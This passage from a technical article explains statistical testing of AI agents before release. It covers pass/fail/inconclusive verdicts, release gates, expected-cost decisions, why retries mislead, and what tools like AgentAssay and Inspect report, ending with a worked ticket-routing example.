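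A difference in behaviour can also justify more runs, provided they form a new test or are part of a planned sequential one. The number of runs should still depend on the pass rates the test has to distinguish. In the usage example for AgentAssay's software, Bhardwaj recommends 17 runs based on the variation in behaviour, then computes the verdict from the pass rate alone. Under the Wilson rule, 17 runs cannot produce a pass at a required rate of 85%, because that takes at least 22 runs even if all of them succeed.

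A difference in behaviour should fail a version only if the tester named the behaviour and set a limit for it before the test. Some behaviours deserve a limit even when the agent succeeds. *TraceDance* (2026) points out that a successful operation can still expose passwords or other credentials. The company might require that fewer than 1% of runs include a refund issued without checking the policy. The tester then also marks each run for this behaviour and applies the same three-way rule as for a required pass rate of 99%, so a pass again takes at least 299 runs. For a limit on average cost, the tester can check whether the whole confidence interval for the average lies below or above the limit.

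The second mark needs a reliable grader too. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers and used automatic detectors to label what the agents did. Human review found that the labels for whether an agent had checked a result were the least reliable (κ = 0.29). A tester who fails versions for skipping a check should therefore have people label a sample of the traces first.

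## Using the verdicts in a release decision

A release pipeline has to ship a new version or hold it back, but the test can return three verdicts. Bhardwaj handles the three verdicts with a release gate, an automatic step that controls whether a version goes live. The gate deploys the version after a pass, provided the tests exercised enough of the agent's tools and behaviour. It blocks the version after a fail and flags it for manual review after an inconclusive verdict.

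AgentAssay reports a pass as exit code 0, a fail as 1 and an inconclusive verdict as 2. Continuous integration systems, which test code changes automatically, treat every code except 0 as a failure. An inconclusive verdict therefore blocks the release, as a fail does, unless the team configures code 2 as a warning.

### Choosing an action by its expected cost

After an inconclusive verdict, a reviewer can hold the version back, run a second test, release it to a few users with monitoring, or ship it to everyone. In the ticket-routing example, shipping a version that is 5 points worse costs $15,000, and holding back a good one costs $2,000. If q is the probability that the version is 5 points worse, shipping costs $15,000q on average and holding costs $2,000(1 − q). Shipping to everyone is therefore cheaper than holding only when q is below about 12%.

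The value of q depends on which test was inconclusive. Suppose again that one new version in five is 5 points worse and the rest are unchanged. With 450 tickets and the specified error rates, the comparison is inconclusive for about 90% of the worse versions and 10% of the unchanged ones, so q rises from 20% to 69%. With 50 tickets per version, the comparison is inconclusive for about 90% of the worse versions and 74% of the unchanged ones, so q is 23%.

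| Action | Cost if 5 points worse | Cost if unchanged | Expected cost after 50 tickets | Expected cost after 450 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship to everyone | $15,000 | $0 | $3,450 | $10,350 |
| Hold | $0 | $2,000 | $1,540 | $620 |
| Test 450 new tickets, ship only after a pass | $1,290 | $740 | $870 | $1,120 |
| Release to 10% of tickets for five days, then decide | $400 | $570 | $530 | $450 |

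The second test costs $540 in labelling and passes a worse version 5% of the time and an unchanged one 90% of the time. The limited release loses $250 if the version is worse and, in the table, an assumed $500 from delay if it isn't. Comparing its 500 tickets with 4,500 handled by the old version gives a test that passes a worse version about 1% of the time and an unchanged one about 97% of the time.

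More testing is a good response to an inconclusive verdict from a small test. After an inconclusive verdict from the large test, more testing costs more than holding the release, because good versions usually pass a large test. These numbers don't account for versions that are, say, 2 points worse, which also tend to get inconclusive verdicts.

Different costs can also reverse the choice. If monitoring could catch and undo a bad release within a day, the loss would be $500, and shipping to everyone would be cheaper than holding whenever q is below 80%. A limited release is unsuitable where one failure does lasting harm, such as revealing a customer's address.

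### Should inconclusive count as a fail or a pass?

Teams that want a fixed rule instead of a calculation can count inconclusive as a fail. Under this rule, a new version is released only if there is enough evidence that it meets the requirement, which protects users who never agreed to take part in a test. But the rule blocks many good releases when the test has few runs. In the earlier example with an 85% requirement, it would block an agent with a 90% success rate about 89% of the time with 50 runs, and it would block every agent with ten runs.

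Counting inconclusive as a pass avoids delaying releases, and it is reasonable when a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. But a team under pressure could then get more releases approved by running fewer tests. With a single run, an exact 95% interval can never lie entirely below 85%, so even an agent that always fails would be released. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time would be released 81% of the time, and with 50 runs less than 0.1% of the time.

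For a final release test, the safer default is to hold the release if the verdict is inconclusive, provided the test includes enough runs for a good version to have a fair chance of passing. Counting an inconclusive verdict as a pass makes more sense for early checks that will be followed by a larger test.

### Why retries suit flaky tests but not agents

Developers already have a routine for flaky tests. Explyt's *Flaky test analysis* defines these as tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail although the code, the test and the environment's configuration stay the same. Common causes are data races, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and tests that interfere with each other. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky.

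The usual response to an intermittent failure is to retry the test now and fix the cause later. pytest-rerunfailures' *Command Line Interface Options* describes a setting that reruns a failing test up to a chosen number of times, and another that makes the session fail if a test passes only on a rerun. Suppose a test of a refund calculation fails one time in 20 because its database starts slowly. With five reruns, the slow database almost never causes a false alarm, while an error in the calculation still makes the test fail on all six attempts.

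An agent's failures are part of what the test measures, so the harness should retry only infrastructure errors. If it reruns a failed test up to five times and accepts any pass, an agent with a 70% pass rate passes 99.9% of the time, and one with a 30% pass rate passes 88% of the time. Customers get one attempt, so they would still see failure rates of 30% and 70%.

### A few runs per change, a full test before release

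Running 450 tickets after every edit to a prompt would be slow and expensive, so teams can spread the work over three tests. The table gives what each can detect for the 90% requirement, using the exact test with a 5% limit on wrong fails:

| When | Tickets | Fail | Pass | True rate it fails about 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 10 | 4 or more wrong | Impossible | 45% |
| Every night | 100 | 16 or more wrong | 4 or fewer wrong | 79% |
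| Before release | 450 | 57 or more wrong | 34 or fewer wrong | 85% |

Ten tickets can reveal a missing tool or a broken prompt, but not a fall from 93% to 85%. Developers can continue after an inconclusive result in either of the first two tests, since neither is used to approve a release. A nightly fail should start an investigation, but a single fail is weak evidence because an agent exactly at the requirement would wrongly fail at least one of 30 nightly tests about 70% of the time.

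Red Hat, a software company, describes a similar schedule. Unit tests with canned model responses run on every change, and tests of the live agent run nightly because they are slow and expensive. By default, the nightly test runs each query eight times and compares the observed pass rate with a threshold, for example 85%, without computing an interval. At that threshold, seven successes are enough to pass, so an agent with a true pass rate of 85% fails 34% of the time, and one with a true rate of 70% passes 26% of the time.

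Red Hat expects some false failures near the threshold and suggests initially setting it 5 to 10% below the target. With eight runs, lowering the threshold from 85% to 80% changes nothing, because an agent still needs seven successes to pass. Lowering it to 75% reduces the false failure rate for an agent with an 85% success rate to about 11%, still above the roughly 5% that Red Hat considers acceptable.

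*Statistical Methods*, a guide to AgentAssay (Bhardwaj, 2026), recommends an α of 10% for exploratory tests, 5% for nightly tests and 1% for production gates, to keep broken code out. But the guide defines α as the maximum probability of reporting a regression that doesn't exist. Lowering it makes a fail verdict harder to reach, which protects good versions from being wrongly failed but doesn't protect users from broken ones. A production gate should instead set a strict limit on the probability that a broken version passes.

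### What current tools report

This is what each tool's documentation describes:

| Tool | Interval | Significance test | Early stopping | Third verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAssay | Wilson | Fisher's exact test or z-test | SPRT | Inconclusive |
| agentrial | Wilson | Fisher's exact test | None for test runs | None |
| pytest-probability | None | None | None | None |
| Inspect with optstop | Wilson, t, bootstrap or credible | None | When the estimate is precise or stable | None |
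| evalstats | Chosen to suit the data | Chosen to suit the data | None | None |

AgentAssay's pytest plugin is the only one with all four features. It shows an inconclusive verdict as a yellow warning with the number of additional runs required. An example on Bhardwaj's package page tests a flight-booking agent with 30 runs against an 80% threshold. Under the Wilson rule, the agent needs at least 29 successes to pass, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% would reach that only 18% of the time. One example in the guide misapplies the verdict rule by calling 18 successes in 20 runs a borderline pass at a 70% threshold. The interval starts just below 70%, so the result is inconclusive.

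agentrial (2026), an open-source test framework, computes intervals but reports only whether an agent meets the threshold. Its sample report shows four scenarios with ten runs each and 31 successes in total. It gives the overall pass rate as 77.5%, with an interval of 68.4% to 84.5%, and fails the agent against an 85% threshold. That interval would be about right for 100 runs. For 40 runs the Wilson interval is 62.5% to 87.7%, which includes the threshold, so the result should be inconclusive.

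pytest-probability labels a mixture of successes and failures "flaky". As pytest-probability's *Running suites* explains, any failed run makes the whole session fail by design, so an agent with a 95% pass rate fails a ten-run session 40% of the time. A team that wants a softer gate can build one from the plugin's machine-readable report.

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail scores and offers standard errors clustered by group. It also suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, but this test is too strict and can miss real differences. The optstop package adds early stopping once an estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying it first in a "shadow mode" that completes every run and reports what stopping early would have saved. Testers who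 need to limit error rates can supply a different rule, such as the SPRT, through the interface described in AISI's *Early Stopping*. Inspect then logs which runs the rule skipped.

evalstats, the package from Arawjo's simulation study, analyses a spreadsheet of finished results. It can correct for a biased judge and marks groups of systems that are statistically tied, but it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

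### One release, from specification to report

Suppose the provider is retiring the model behind the old ticket-routing agent, so the company tests a new version under the specification given earlier. Both versions run on the same 450 tickets in random order. Infrastructure errors interrupt seven of the 900 runs. Five replacement runs produce results, but two runs of the new version remain unscored.

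The new version routes 412 tickets correctly. It needs 416 to pass the 90% requirement and would fail with 393 or fewer, so this part is inconclusive. Counting the two unscored runs as successes gives 414, which is still inconclusive. The old version routes 420 correctly, and the interval for the drop lies below the 5-point margin, so the comparison passes. The claim requires both parts to pass, so the overall verdict is inconclusive.

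The report should contain everything a reader needs to check that verdict:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Required pass rate and margin | θ = 90%; δ = 5 points |
| Successes and runs | New version: 412 of 450 (91.6%); old version: 420 of 450 (93.3%); 22 tickets lost and 14 gained |
| Invalid runs | 7 infrastructure errors; 5 replaced; 2 unscored and counted as failures; same verdicts if counted as successes |
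| 90% intervals | New version's pass rate: 89.1% to 93.6% (exact); drop: −0.5 to 4.0 points (Bonett-Price) |
| Tests and p-values | Pass rate at most 90%: exact binomial test, p = 0.15; drop of at least 5 points: paired non-inferiority test, p = 0.009 |
| Effect size | Observed drop of 1.8 points |
| Stopping rule | 450 tickets, fixed in advance; one analysis; α = 5% for each part |
| Grader | Code compares the queue with a person's label; a second person disagreed on 1 of 100 relabelled tickets; no correction applied |
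| Versions | Both agents' code, prompts, tools and settings; dated model versions; test dates |
| Verdict | Requirement inconclusive; comparison passed; overall inconclusive |

If the true rate is 92%, a new test would need about 1,770 tickets for a 90% chance of passing. Labelling them would cost about $2,100, more than holding back a good version. The possible loss from shipping is small, however. If the true rate is at the lower end of the interval, the version falls 0.9 points short of the requirement, which costs $90 a day, or $2,700 over 30 days. With a uniform prior, the version has about a 15% chance of falling short at all, so the expected cost of shipping is roughly $400, compared with $1,700 for holding.

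The reviewer therefore approves a release to 10% of tickets first, in case production reveals a problem that the test missed. The receiving teams send back misrouted tickets, and the company uses these returns to grade the version. Because the company checks the results continuously, it uses the betting test described earlier and withdraws the version if the money reaches 20. If the version's true rate in production were 80%, reaching 20 would take about 67 tickets on average, fewer than the version receives in a day.

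The verdict stays inconclusive even though the company ships the new version. A correct summary would be "The new version routed 91.6% of 450 tickets correctly (90% interval 89.1% to 93.6%), so the test does not establish whether it meets the 90% requirement." It would be an overstatement to write "The new version meets the 90% requirement, with 91.6% of tickets routed correctly."

The Python library paired-eval advises against ever reporting "no difference" and recommends stating the size of the effect that the data rule out. In this comparison, the data rule out a drop of more than 4 points at the chosen confidence level, but they don't show that the two versions are equally good.
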